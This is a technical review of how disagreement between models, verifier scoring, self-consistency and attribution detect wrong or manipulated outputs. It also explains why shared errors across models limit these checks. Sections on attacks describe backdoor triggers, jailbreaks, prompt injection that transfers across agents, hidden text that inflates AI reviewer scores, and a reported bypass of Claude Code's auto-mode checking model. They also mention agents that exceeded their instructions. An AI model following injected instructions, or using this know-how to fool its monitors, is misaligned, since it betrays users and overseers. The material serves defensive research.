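On CIFAR-10 photographs, the ensemble detected 68.1% of the pictures altered by a strong attack. It wrongly flagged 4.6% of clean pictures and also flagged 39.2% of those with harmless random noise. When the attacker did not know about the ensemble, the ensemble detected only 6.4% of the altered pictures and mislabelled half of those it accepted. Detection fell from 48.8% to 27.1% with a second attack, which was designed to produce a wrong label and agreement between the classifiers at the same time.

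Nguyen-Son, Hidano and colleagues (2021), in *SEPP*, applied the idea to text without training the classifiers to disagree. In one negative film review, the PWWS attack replaced "script" with "hand" and "ace" with "genius", and a small convolutional network (CNN) then labelled the review positive. These are the probabilities that five classifiers gave to "negative", along with those for an unaltered negative review that the CNN got wrong:

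| Classifier | Original review | Altered review | Unaltered review the CNN got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN (under attack) | 0.87 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| BERT | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| RoBERTa | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| XLNet | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.95 |

SEPP takes the attacked classifier's predicted label and computes the gap between that classifier's probability for the label and each other classifier's. It also counts how many of the others predict a different label. A small neural network then uses these numbers to predict whether the text is altered. The gaps are 0.07 to 0.17 for the original review and 0.35 to 0.57 for the altered one, and the count rises from 0 to 4.

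Nobody altered the review in the last column, but its gaps are 0.46 to 0.53 and its count is also 4. These values indicate that the CNN is probably wrong, but they don't establish that someone attacked it. The main detection test avoided this problem because it paired altered reviews with originals that the attacked classifier had labelled correctly.

In that test, SEPP classified 96.3% of film reviews correctly as altered or original. Averaging the five classifiers' probabilities gave 94.6%, and a RoBERTa model trained to spot altered text reached 95.0%. But PWWS often repeats the same replacements, so a trained detector could memorise them. When Nguyen-Son and colleagues allowed no replacement to recur, RoBERTa fell to 50.0%, SEPP to 89.6% and averaging to 89.1%. The training set was also much smaller in this test, which may explain part of the fall. Comparing the classifiers still worked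 when a detector could not rely on recognising particular words, but SEPP was only slightly more accurate than a simple average.

SEPP can also correct the label by averaging the other classifiers' probabilities. Its accuracy depended a good deal on which classifiers were included. Averaging the CNN and RoBERTa alone gave the correct label for 95.7% of the attacked film reviews, slightly more than averaging all five classifiers (94.0%), while the CNN and the LSTM together gave only 68.0%. On short film comments, with an average length of 8.7 words, SEPP restored accuracy against the TextFooler attack to only 63.4%. Changing a few words in such a short text often misleads the other classifiers too.

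### Having a second model read the answer

A generated answer has no fixed list of labels to compare, but a second model can compute how probable the answer is. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, call this second model the verifier. It reads the question and the finished answer in one pass and writes nothing itself. If the answer has T tokens and p_v stands for the verifier's probabilities, the two scores are

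cross-model perplexity = exp[ −(1/T) Σₜ log p_v(token t | question, earlier tokens) ]

cross-model entropy = −(1/T) Σₜ Σ_w p_v(w | question, earlier tokens) × log p_v(w | question, earlier tokens),

where w runs over every token the verifier could have written at that point. Perplexity is high when the verifier gives the actual answer a low probability. Entropy is high when the verifier spreads its probability over many tokens, whichever one the first model wrote.

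In their example, a model answers that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942. Suppose the verifier gives the token "1942" a probability of 0.02 and "1941" a probability of 0.98. The perplexity is 1/0.02 = 50, but the entropy is only 0.10, because the verifier is confident in a different answer. If the verifier spread its probability evenly over 50 years, including 1942, the perplexity would still be 50, but the entropy would be 3.91.

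Gorbett and Jana tested seven open models, from Gemma-3 with 270 million parameters to Llama-3 with 8 billion. In every pair, the verifier was at least as accurate as the model it checked. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, cross-model perplexity had a mean AUROC of 0.727 over 15 pairs, compared with 0.595 for the answering model's own entropy and 0.607 for its own perplexity. The best result was an AUROC of 0.896, when Qwen-7B checked OLMo-7B, a model of the same size. OLMo-7B's own entropy did no better than guessing (0.503).

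The method was less reliable on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. When the models had a passage to read, the answering model's own perplexity beat cross-model perplexity in 6 of 14 pairs:

| Answering model | Verifier | Own perplexity | Cross-model perplexity | Cross-model entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | 0.885 | 0.825 | 0.922 |
| Llama-3-8B | Qwen-7B | 0.885 | 0.772 | 0.875 |
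| Llama-3-8B | OLMo-7B | 0.885 | 0.587 | 0.824 |
| Llama-1B | Qwen-7B | 0.810 | 0.688 | 0.789 |
| Qwen-0.5B | Llama-3-8B | 0.730 | 0.616 | 0.521 |
| Qwen-0.5B | Llama-1B | 0.730 | 0.520 | 0.554 |

One reason may be that perplexity penalises differences in wording as well as errors. If the verifier would have written "the United Kingdom", a correct answer of "Britain" gets a low probability. Entropy is less sensitive to this, and it outperformed cross-model perplexity in five of these six pairs. The verifier may also lack the same knowledge as the model it checks. When Qwen-7B checked Mistral-7B, which was almost equally accurate, cross-model perplexity had an AUROC of 0.421, worse than guessing, while Mistral-7B's own entropy had an AUROC of 0.847.

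On MMLU, the AUROC did not depend on how much more accurate the verifier was, so a model of similar size from another developer can be enough. On TriviaQA, the AUROC rose with the difference in accuracy (a correlation of 0.63), so a stronger verifier is the better choice. Both findings come from only about a dozen pairs of models.

Gorbett and Jana also used the scores to choose which questions to pass to the verifier for a new answer. Averaged over every possible share of questions passed on, cross-model perplexity recovered 80% of the accuracy gap between the two models on MMLU. The answering model's own entropy recovered 55%, and choosing questions at random would recover 50%.

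### Asking one model several times

Self-consistency checks need only one model. The program samples several answers to the same question and measures how well they agree, for example by the share that match the most common answer. Semantic entropy first groups the answers by meaning, putting two in the same group if each implies the other. It then computes

semantic entropy = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. Ten answers with the same meaning give 0, and an even split between two meanings gives 0.69. A model that gives the same wrong answer ten times also gets 0, so the measure cannot detect a confident error.

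Gorbett and Jana compared this with checks that use a second model, for pairs in which the verifier was more than five percentage points more accurate:

| Check | MMLU | TriviaQA with passage | TriviaQA without passage | GSM8K (school mathematics) | Extra work per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the verifier if the answer is right | 0.518 | 0.510 | 0.526 | 0.603 | one pass |
| Cross-model entropy | 0.628 | 0.759 | 0.737 | 0.621 | one pass |
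| Cross-model perplexity | 0.749 | 0.679 | 0.761 | 0.623 | one pass |
| Comparing with the verifier's own answer | 0.756 | 0.782 | 0.789 | 0.898 | one written answer |
| Semantic entropy | 0.611 | 0.747 | 0.804 | 0.728 | ten written answers and grouping |

On MMLU, cross-model perplexity did about as well as comparing answers. Each answer there is a single letter, so measuring its probability under the verifier is almost the same as checking whether the verifier would choose it. On GSM8K, where long solutions contain many tokens that have little to do with the error, comparing final answers worked far better. But in most of those model pairs, the verifier was much more accurate than the model it checked, so an operator who already had the verifier's answer could use that instead.

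### Subtracting a model's own variation

If two models give different answers, the cause may be that one of them answers almost at random. Hamidieh and colleagues separate this from a real difference between the models by sampling several answers from each and comparing their meanings:

- within-model variation = 1 − the average similarity among the model's own answers
- between-model variation = 1 − the average similarity between its answers and the other models' answers
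- gap = between-model variation − within-model variation

Suppose a model's answers have an average similarity of 0.95 to each other and 0.40 to the other models' answers. The within-model variation is 0.05, the between-model variation is 0.60 and the gap is 0.55. A self-consistency check would accept this model's answer, but the gap shows that the model consistently gives an answer that differs from the other models' answers. If its answers had a similarity of only 0.45 to each other, the between-model variation would still be 0.60, but the gap would be 0.05. Sampling this model repeatedly would then be enough to show the uncertainty.

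The published formula compares each answer with itself and with the others. With two samples, half of the comparisons are self-comparisons with a similarity of exactly 1, which makes the model look more consistent than it is and inflates the gap. An operator who uses few samples should leave the self-comparisons out.

Hamidieh and colleagues tested the measure on ten tasks. Among the 5% of answers with the least within-model variation, wrong answers had a significantly larger gap than right ones, so the measure helps catch confident errors. This difference shrank as within-model variation rose. Their overall score adds the gap to the within-model variation, which gives the between-model variation. With all tasks pooled, the overall score had an AUROC of 0.746, against 0.707 for within-model variation alone. Both scores used ten answers per question, with two from each of five models for the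 overall score and ten from one model for within-model variation, so the improvement did not come from extra sampling.

The largest gains in AUROC were 0.15 on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents, 0.14 on a set of conversational questions and 0.13 on German-to-English translation. The last two gains are less certain because each of those tests used 100 prompts and the models got 91% to 97% of them right, so each AUROC depends on only three to nine wrong answers. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

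The gap is most useful when the models tend to answer the same questions correctly, because their correct answers are then similar and only their wrong ones differ. On open-ended tasks, good answers can differ too. On XSum, which asks for one-sentence news summaries, the gap alone had an AUROC of 0.31 for Qwen2.5-7B, so its good summaries usually had larger gaps than its bad ones. Qwen2.5-7B was also right far more often than the others (48% against 12% to 20%), so much of the disagreement probably came from the other models' mistakes. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions and allows varied answers, the overall score ranged from 0.46 to 0.63 across models.

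### Tests on manipulated inputs and models

Most recent evidence on disagreement concerns ordinary errors. Neither Gorbett and Jana nor Hamidieh and colleagues tested manipulated inputs, which can make a model more certain. *ConfGuard* (2025) found that a model with a backdoor writes the attacker's text with unusually high and steady token probabilities, so a check that relies on varied answers would miss the attack.

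Min, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *Propaganda AI*, therefore look for a model that is certain and also differs from its peers. They sample six answers to each prompt, group them by meaning and compute

suspicion = 0.4 × confidence + 0.6 × divergence.

Confidence is 100 when all six answers have the same meaning. Divergence, also out of 100, combines the share of other models that disagree and the strength of their disagreement. The method flags a model if its semantic entropy is at most 0.3, at least 60% of the other models disagree with it, and its suspicion score is at least 85. A perfectly consistent model therefore needs a divergence of at least 75 to be flagged.

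To test this, they fine-tuned four open models on 100 negative answers about a public figure, mixed with 100 balanced answers on other subjects. The method flagged 71% to 100% of the prompts about that person, depending on the model, while the scores of unaltered copies stayed low. The lowest rate, 71.4%, equals 5 out of 7, so the samples may be small.

The method also flagged ordinary models. Mistral-7B consistently denied that there were any valid philosophical arguments for uncertainty about vaccines, while other models described some. Nobody is known to have planted that answer, so Min and colleagues treat a flag as a reason for review, not as proof of tampering.

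*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes an experiment that AI agents largely designed and ran to test whether semantic entropy could detect jailbreaks. The theory was that a jailbreak would produce a mixture of refusals and harmful answers. Semantic entropy missed 85% to 98% of the harmful prompts, and simpler measures of variation consistently did better. In most of the misses, the model gave nearly identical refusals, which count as perfectly consistent. A refusal means that the attack failed, so these misses matter more to an operator who wants to identify attackers than to one who only wants to block harmful answers.

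Comparing a single model's outputs on changed inputs has given stronger results against backdoors. *Probe before You Talk* (2025) attaches the suspect input to a harmful request that the model normally refuses. If the input contains a trigger that turns off refusals, the model's response to the request changes sharply. The average AUROC across several backdoored models was 0.996. The test detects only triggers that turn off refusals, so it would miss one that changes how a model labels a film review.

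*Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) masks tokens of the input and measures how much the predicted answer changes. It also estimates whether each token fits its context. The models it tests generate text by filling in masked tokens, so masks are a normal part of their input. Across 40 settings, with two attacks and four models, the method detected 99.3% of backdoored inputs at a false-alarm rate of 5%, and located the trigger more than 99% of the time. At that false-alarm rate, if one input in a thousand contained a trigger, only about 2% of flagged inputs would contain one.

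For prompt injection, the changed input can be another version of the same web page, such as its plain text. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) found that a model may miss an attack in one version of a page and detect it in another. It also compared how 15 models behaved when carrying out a task and when asked to look for attacks. When a model followed an injected instruction, it flagged the same page in the separate detection test 74% of the time. A second call to the same model could therefore catch about three-quarters of successful injections, but it would also raise false alarms. Claude Opus 5.5, which had the lowest false-alarm rate of the leading models, still flagged about 4% to 5% of harmless pages.

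## When several models make the same mistake

A disagreement check cannot catch false agreement, where two models accept the same false claim. How often this happens depends on each model's error rate and how much their errors overlap.

### The false-agreement rate

For each false claim, let E₁ be 1 if the first model accepts it and 0 if it rejects it, and define E₂ the same way for the second model. Over all the false claims, the averages of E₁ and E₂ are the error rates p₁ and p₂. The average of E₁E₂ is the false-agreement rate FA, because the product is 1 only when both models err.

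The covariance of E₁ and E₂ is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, or FA − p₁p₂. It also equals their correlation ρ times their standard deviations, and a variable that is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0 has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). Therefore

FA = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term is the overlap that unrelated errors would produce by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from the models erring on the same claims. Disagreement with the other model exposes a fraction 1 − FA / min(p₁, p₂) of the better model's errors.

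With error rates of 10% and 5%, the formula gives:

| Correlation between errors | False agreement | Better model's errors exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 77% |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 3.8% | 25% |
| 0.69 (the maximum) | 5.0% | 0% |

If the two models' errors were independent, comparing the models would miss 5 of 1,000 false claims. With an error correlation of 0.3, it would miss about 25. At the maximum possible correlation, the weaker model repeats every error of the better one, so the comparison is useless.

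Switching to a less correlated model can increase false agreement if the new model makes more errors. Suppose the operator replaces the model that errs on 5% of false claims with one that errs on 15%, and the correlation falls from 0.3 to 0.1. False agreement rises slightly, to 2.6%.

### Fifteen models judging the same claims

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana introduced this analysis for AI oversight in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. They tested 15 open-weight models, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, on five datasets of true and false claims. They used each model to score claims in two ways. The first was the probability of "yes" when the prompt asked whether the claim was true. The second was a probe, a small linear classifier trained on the model's internal activations to separate true claims from false ones. Mass-mean probes use the difference between the average activations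 for true and false claims, and logistic probes use logistic regression.

With thresholds set so that the models' outputs and the mass-mean probes accepted equally many claims, the outputs falsely agreed on 13.3% of false claims and the probes on 9.1%. The probes did better because each was more accurate, which lowered the chance overlap p₁p₂ from 9.3% to 5.4%. The part due to correlation hardly changed, from 4.0% to 3.7%. On average, a second probe exposed only about 40% of the better probe's errors.

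Operators often choose a checking model from a different developer, hoping that its errors will be independent. Pairing models from different families cut the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 with mass-mean probes, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With logistic probes, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

The formula shows why the benefit is so small. Within the three families that had more than one model, correlation and chance overlap each accounted for 4.9 of the 9.8 percentage points. Pairing models across families reduced the part due to correlation to 3.8 points, but the part due to chance overlap rose to 5.1. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so testing a particular pair on labelled examples is much more informative than knowing who made the models.

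### Checking with contradictory claims

Measuring false agreement normally requires knowing which claims are false. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana also describe a check that needs no labels. It pairs each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72", so that exactly one is true. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. If two models each accept both claims, they have made the same mistake, and the operator can establish this without doing the arithmetic.

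Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs, and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In six of those 10, both models also accept the true claim. The check shows a false-agreement rate of at least 6%, but the real rate is 10%. In the other four pairs, at least one model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one. Its verdicts are consistent, so the check can't distinguish them from correct ones.

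No analysis of the verdicts alone can prove more than this minimum. If both models accept one claim and reject its opposite, they are either both right or both wrong, and their verdicts would be the same in either case.

For the models' outputs, the check certified 71% to 98% of false agreement, depending on the dataset. Much of this came from a tendency to answer "yes" to everything, which produces many contradictions. With that bias removed, the range was 30% to 78%. For probes trained on both claims of each pair, it was 5% to 77%. A model that answers consistently gives a result near zero no matter how many errors it shares with another model, so a low result doesn't show that shared errors are rare. The check also requires that the two claims in a pair not both be true. If a program mistakenly generates a pair in which both are true, two models that correctly accept both claims will be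 counted as sharing an error.

On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that two models' outputs both accepted were false, after correction for the "yes" bias. The check could certify only 2% to 11%.

To look for the rest, the researchers trained a detector on both models' activations to rank the accepted claims by how likely they were to be false agreements. With mass-mean probes, its AUROC was 0.82 on the kind of data it was trained on. On new datasets, its AUROC was 0.64 to 0.66, depending on the probe, and for some pairs of models it was worse than guessing. With mass-mean probes, reviewing the top-ranked 10% of accepted claims in a new dataset uncovered 11% to 39% of the false agreements, compared with about 10% for a random sample of the same size.

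A detector trained on the better single model's activations did slightly better than one trained on both models' activations. Ranking the same claims with logistic probes trained only to tell true from false reached 0.90. An operator with labelled data would therefore do better to train a good truth probe than a special detector for shared errors. Without further labels, ranking claims by how close the less certain of the two probes was to its decision boundary gave 0.77 with logistic probes and 0.71 with mass-mean probes.

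### Agreeing on the same wrong answer

Two models that are both wrong about a yes-or-no claim agree, so comparing their answers doesn't reveal the error. When there are more possible answers, they can give different wrong ones, and the disagreement shows that at least one is wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often wrong answers coincide. Among 71 models on Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same option 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, the figure was 42%, against 13% for random choice.

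Random choice is a low baseline for agreement on wrong answers, since some wrong options are more plausible than others. But comparing models' answers won't reveal an error they share, whatever the reason they agree. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more wrong answers. So did more accurate models, even when their developers and architectures differed.

Shared errors also distort evaluations in which one model grades another. The grader marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have made the same mistake. Kim and colleagues found that each grader overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company.

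Models also make similar errors when they forecast events. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) compared forecasts by three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. This figure overstates how much the models share mistakes, because two forecasters who both correctly give an event a 70% chance will have identical errors whatever happens. Still, the errors of human forecasters typically have a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.3.

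Agreement among one model's repeated answers can be just as misleading. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed repeated answers to GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of its 50 samples on about three-quarters of the questions, and 48% of those answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini was about as accurate overall but reached that level of agreement on fewer questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong.

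### How little a vote can add

If models made errors independently, a majority vote would correct most of them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. The models averaged 75% accuracy, and at that level 15 independent models would produce a correct majority about 98% of the time. The actual majority vote was 84.3% accurate, below the best single model's 90.5%. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

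For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the vote could not identify which. The vote still beat the average model by ten points, so it remains a reasonable choice for an operator who has no labelled questions and doesn't know which model is best. A few of the hardest questions were unfair, for example because they referred to a document missing from the prompt.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how much independent information a panel contains. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, and the majority label from 100 people served as the right answer. A formula from survey sampling gives the effective number of votes as

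k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ̄),

where k is the number of judges and ρ̄ the average correlation between their errors. Here ρ̄ was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all be wrong together. The panel scored 72.0%, and its best member scored 71.8%. On a second dataset, the best member scored 84.2% and the panel 77.7%. Weighting the judges by accuracy or estimating their individual error patterns closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and a panel of independent judges. Judges from different families had an average correlation of 0.389, only slightly below the average for the whole panel.

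Some of these shared errors are debatable, because human annotators often disagreed about the right label. But even on questions where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.67 independent ones. On a separate task with clearer answers, choosing the better of two responses, they were equivalent to 1.99.

Correlations between pairs of models' errors do not determine how often three or more models err together. Suppose models A, B and C answer four questions. In one case, all three err on the first question, only A errs on the second, only B on the third and only C on the fourth. In another, A and B err on the first, A and C on the second, B and C on the third, and no model errs on the fourth. In both cases, each model errs on two questions and each pair errs together on one, so the pairwise correlations are all zero. But all three models err together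 on one question in the first case and on none in the second.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) directly measured how often all the models in a group get the same question wrong. If this happens on a share β of the questions, no vote or method of picking one model's answer can be right more than 1 − β of the time. All 67 models tested failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, while a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted only 2.3%. With so few shared failures, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%. Comparing answers could still catch some of these cases, because models that all fail on a mathematics problem may give different wrong answers.

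### Choosing models that err differently

An operator could instead look for models that work differently, whoever made them. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) use a file compressor to estimate how similarly two models work. If the models' responses to the same prompt share a lot of structure, they take up much less space when compressed together than when compressed separately. Tieman and Markou then subtract the similarity that comes from the responses' length and mix of characters.

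They computed the measure for 38 models from responses to everyday chat prompts, then tested groups of five models on ten unrelated benchmarks. The groups that scored as most diverse gave 11.4 wrong majority answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for groups of similar accuracy. That is about a tenth fewer, achieved without any labels from the target task. When four of the five models had to agree, the diverse groups mostly left more questions unanswered, and the answers they did give were correct no more often than those of the comparison groups.

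### Attacks that work on every member

An attacker can try to make several models agree on a wrong answer. If every member of an ensemble reads the same web page, they all read any instruction hidden in it. If the instruction works on all of them, they all give the attacker's answer, and comparing their answers won't reveal the attack. An attacker can also test an attack on several models before using it, so error correlations measured on ordinary questions may understate the danger.

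Suppose two agents each follow 20% of injected instructions. If their failures are unrelated, 4% of the instructions work on both, and comparing the two agents exposes 80% of the first one's failures. If 80% of the instructions that work on the first also work on the second, 16% work on both, and the comparison exposes only 20% of the first one's failures. The 20% rate is close to the average in *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of injected instructions in which attacks succeeded in 19.6% of runs across 19 models.

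Some attacks transfer well between models. In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025), instructions that hijacked GPT-5 also hijacked the other agents 82.5% of the time on average, compared with 39.1% for instructions that hijacked DeepSeek-R1. The attacks that succeeded against the most resistant model were roughly a subset of those that succeeded against weaker ones. An instruction that hijacks a strong model will therefore probably hijack a weak one too, so a weak model is a poor check on a strong one, though a strong model should be a better check on a weak one.

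Hidden text in a research paper can raise the scores given by several AI reviewers or by only some of them. In *Give a Positive Review Only* (2025), hidden text tuned on GPT-5 raised that model's scores by 2.23 points, DeepSeek-Chat's by 2.72 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 2.19. Comparing the three models' scores would reveal little, because they all rose by similar amounts. Text tuned on DeepSeek-Chat, however, raised GPT-5's scores by only 0.15 points, so the two models' scores would have differed sharply.

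*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against the argument. Attacks on a single small judge, Gemma-3-4B, succeeded 73.8% of the time, but a vote by a committee of seven different models reduced this to 19.3%. Part of the improvement must come from adding judges that were individually harder to fool. Attacks also transferred between open models at rates of up to 62.6%.

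An alarm that goes off when models disagree should miss fewer attacks than a majority vote, because an attack must fool every model to avoid the alarm but only a majority to change the result of a vote. In the seven-model committee, an alarm triggered by any disagreement would have missed at most 19.3% of the attacks, and probably far fewer. However, it would also have gone off whenever one model made an ordinary mistake.

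Adversarial text may transfer between models less than injected instructions do. Averaging the predictions of several classifiers corrected the labels of most of the altered film reviews that Nguyen-Son and colleagues tested, but those attacks did not target the ensemble. In image experiments by Bagnall and colleagues, detection fell sharply when the attacker tried to make the models agree as well as produce a wrong label.

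The check with contradictory claims helps little here. If a planted text leads two models to accept a false claim and consistently reject its opposite, their verdicts contain no contradiction for the check to detect.

### Withholding the untrusted text

One remedy is to keep the untrusted text away from the checking model, so that an instruction hidden in it can affect only the main model. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this approach in Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. Before the agent takes a risky action, a second model decides whether to allow it. The second model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the web pages, files and other results the agent has read. It also doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might lead it to make a bad decision.

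Suppose a file contains an instruction to send passwords to an outside address, and the agent tries to follow it. The checking model never reads the file, but it can detect that the user didn't ask for anything like this. However, it also lacks legitimate information, so if the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the checking model can't determine whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up.

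In Anthropic's tests, the system blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by mistake. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data and 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate for that group could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. Neither miss rate directly measures protection against injected instructions, because the real cases involved overeager agents and the leak attempts were generated for the test.

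The main agent still reads the untrusted text and, if hijacked, may choose an action that looks consistent with the user's request. A separate detector therefore scans incoming material and adds a warning when it finds a likely injection. An attacker can try to fool the detector too, because it also reads the untrusted text.

Withholding the text from the checking model works only if that model can judge the output without it. It often can when the output is an action, such as deleting a file or sending data. But a model that checks a summary for accuracy has to read the source, including any instruction hidden there.

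According to *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, the researcher Johann Rehberger reported a working attack on auto mode. Anthropic replied that the checking model is a best-effort safeguard that cannot be expected to catch a series of steps that each look harmless. Anthropic recommended isolating the agent from the rest of the computer and restricting its network access, which limits the damage when the checking model approves a harmful action.

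## Choosing between attribution and disagreement checks, and combining them

Attribution is usually too slow to run on every output, and ensemble disagreement can't locate the text that caused a bad one. An operator who needs to detect bad outputs and find the text that caused them has to combine the two methods.

| | Feature attribution | Ensemble disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| What it reveals | the words or passages that moved the output | that at least one output is probably wrong |
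| Access needed | outputs, ideally with probabilities; the model's internals for gradients and attention | outputs; the second model's probabilities if it only reads the answer |
| Model calls per input | about one per word or passage for leave-one-out, often 1,000 or more for LIME and SHAP | one pass for a verifier, about ten answers for self-consistency |
| Training examples | none to explain one output, but often thousands to train a detector on the scores | usually none, though setting the threshold takes normal traffic |
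| Typical blind spot | several passages that can each cause the output alone | mistakes that all the models share |

Both groups have exceptions. WDR, for example, uses attribution scores to detect anomalies, and some methods that compare labels across changed copies of a text also identify a suspicious word.

### Tests of both on the same inputs

Few studies have run both kinds of check on the same manipulated inputs. *VoteTRANS* (Nguyen-Son, Hidano and colleagues, 2023) came close by comparing WDR with a vote. The method replaces each word of a text in turn with several synonyms, and the attacked classifier and a second classifier label every version. If the most common label for any word's versions differs from the label of the full text, or ties with another, the method flags the text. In one example, an attack changed "test wireless public transport" to "tryout radiocommunication public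 transport", and the classifier's label for the news item changed from science to business. Replacing "radiocommunication" with "radio" or "wireless" restored the science label.

Across 14 combinations of classifier, texts and attack, VoteTRANS had an average F1 score of 93.0%, compared with 85.4% for WDR. But it took its synonyms from the same program the attacker had used. In the seven combinations where Nguyen-Son and colleagues also tried synonyms from a different attack, VoteTRANS's average fell from 91.5% to 88.3%, compared with 83.8% for WDR.

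On news items altered to fool a small convolutional network, WDR scored 91.1%, VoteTRANS without a second classifier scored 95.2%, and VoteTRANS with RoBERTa as the second classifier scored 96.5%. Most of VoteTRANS's lead in this test came from trying real synonyms, and comparing models added the other 1.3 points.

VoteTRANS is also slow on normal texts, because it stops early only when it finds a suspicious word. With RoBERTa as the second classifier, it took 0.4 seconds on an altered film review and 17.5 seconds on a normal one. WDR took about one second. Since nearly all real inputs are normal, VoteTRANS would take the longer time on almost every input.

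Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, offer a comparison on agents that read untrusted text. CausalArmor steps in when an agent proposes a risky action, such as sending money. It computes a leave-one-out score for the user's request and for each tool result the agent has read:

score of part X = [ log p(action | everything) − log p(action | everything except X) ] / number of tokens in the action.

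If any tool result scores higher than the user's request, a language model removes the instructions from that result. The program then blanks out the agent's later reasoning, which the attack may already have influenced, and the agent chooses its action again.

MELON, an earlier defence, runs the agent a second time without the user's request and compares the two actions. Agreement is the warning sign here, because an action the agent would take without the user's request probably comes from the untrusted text.

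Kim and colleagues ran both on AgentDojo, a benchmark of injected instructions in banking, travel and office tasks. The last two columns average the results for three styles of injection:

| Agent | Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Running time, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | none | 53.6% | 1.00 | 43.8% | 17.2% |
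| Gemini 2.5 Flash | MELON | 49.5% | 2.21 | 24.5% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | CausalArmor | 56.3% | 1.30 | 52.7% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | none | 89.4% | 1.00 | 83.8% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | MELON | 74.3% | 2.31 | 41.9% | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | CausalArmor | 82.5% | 1.27 | 83.5% | 0.2% |

Both defences stopped nearly every attack, so the results don't show which signal detects attacks better. CausalArmor ran faster and let the agents finish far more tasks. Part of that advantage comes from its response to an alarm, which is to clean the text and let the agent continue. A fairer test of the two signals would use the same response for both.

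### Why scores from separate papers cannot be ranked

There are few direct comparisons, and scores from different papers can't replace them because the same method can score differently depending on how it was set up. On PWWS attacks against BERT, WDR had F1 scores of 92.4% on film reviews and 92.5% on news items in the VoteTRANS paper, but 95.0% and 95.9% in the MLMD paper. Zhang and colleagues tuned WDR for its best results in the MLMD paper, whereas Nguyen-Son and colleagues trained it on attacks against a different classifier in the VoteTRANS paper.

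That gap is large enough to reverse a ranking. On the news items, MLMD scored 96.1% in its own paper, and VoteTRANS scored 94.6% in its own. VoteTRANS ranks higher if the two are compared by their improvement over WDR, which was 2.1 points for VoteTRANS and only 0.2 for MLMD.

Results are even harder to compare across the two families, because most tests of disagreement between language models use ordinary mistakes and report AUROC, while most tests of attribution detectors use altered texts in balanced sets and report F1 scores. An AUROC of 0.73 on exam questions cannot be compared directly with an F1 score of 0.92 on film reviews.

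### Screening every output and explaining a few

Suppose an operator has 100,000 answers to check. A verifier reads each answer once, which takes 100,000 calls, and flags 1% of the answers. Explaining the 1,000 flagged answers with 1,000 calls each takes another million calls. The total is 1.1 million calls, compared with 100 million for explaining every answer.

Running attribution only on the answers the verifier flags saves work, but it leaves out the bad answers the verifier misses. If 100 of the answers are bad and the verifier flags 60 of them, even a perfect attribution method can find the cause of only 60. If attribution succeeds nine times in ten, the operator finds 54 causes. The 40 bad answers the verifier missed go out unexplained, and the operator gets no alert about them.

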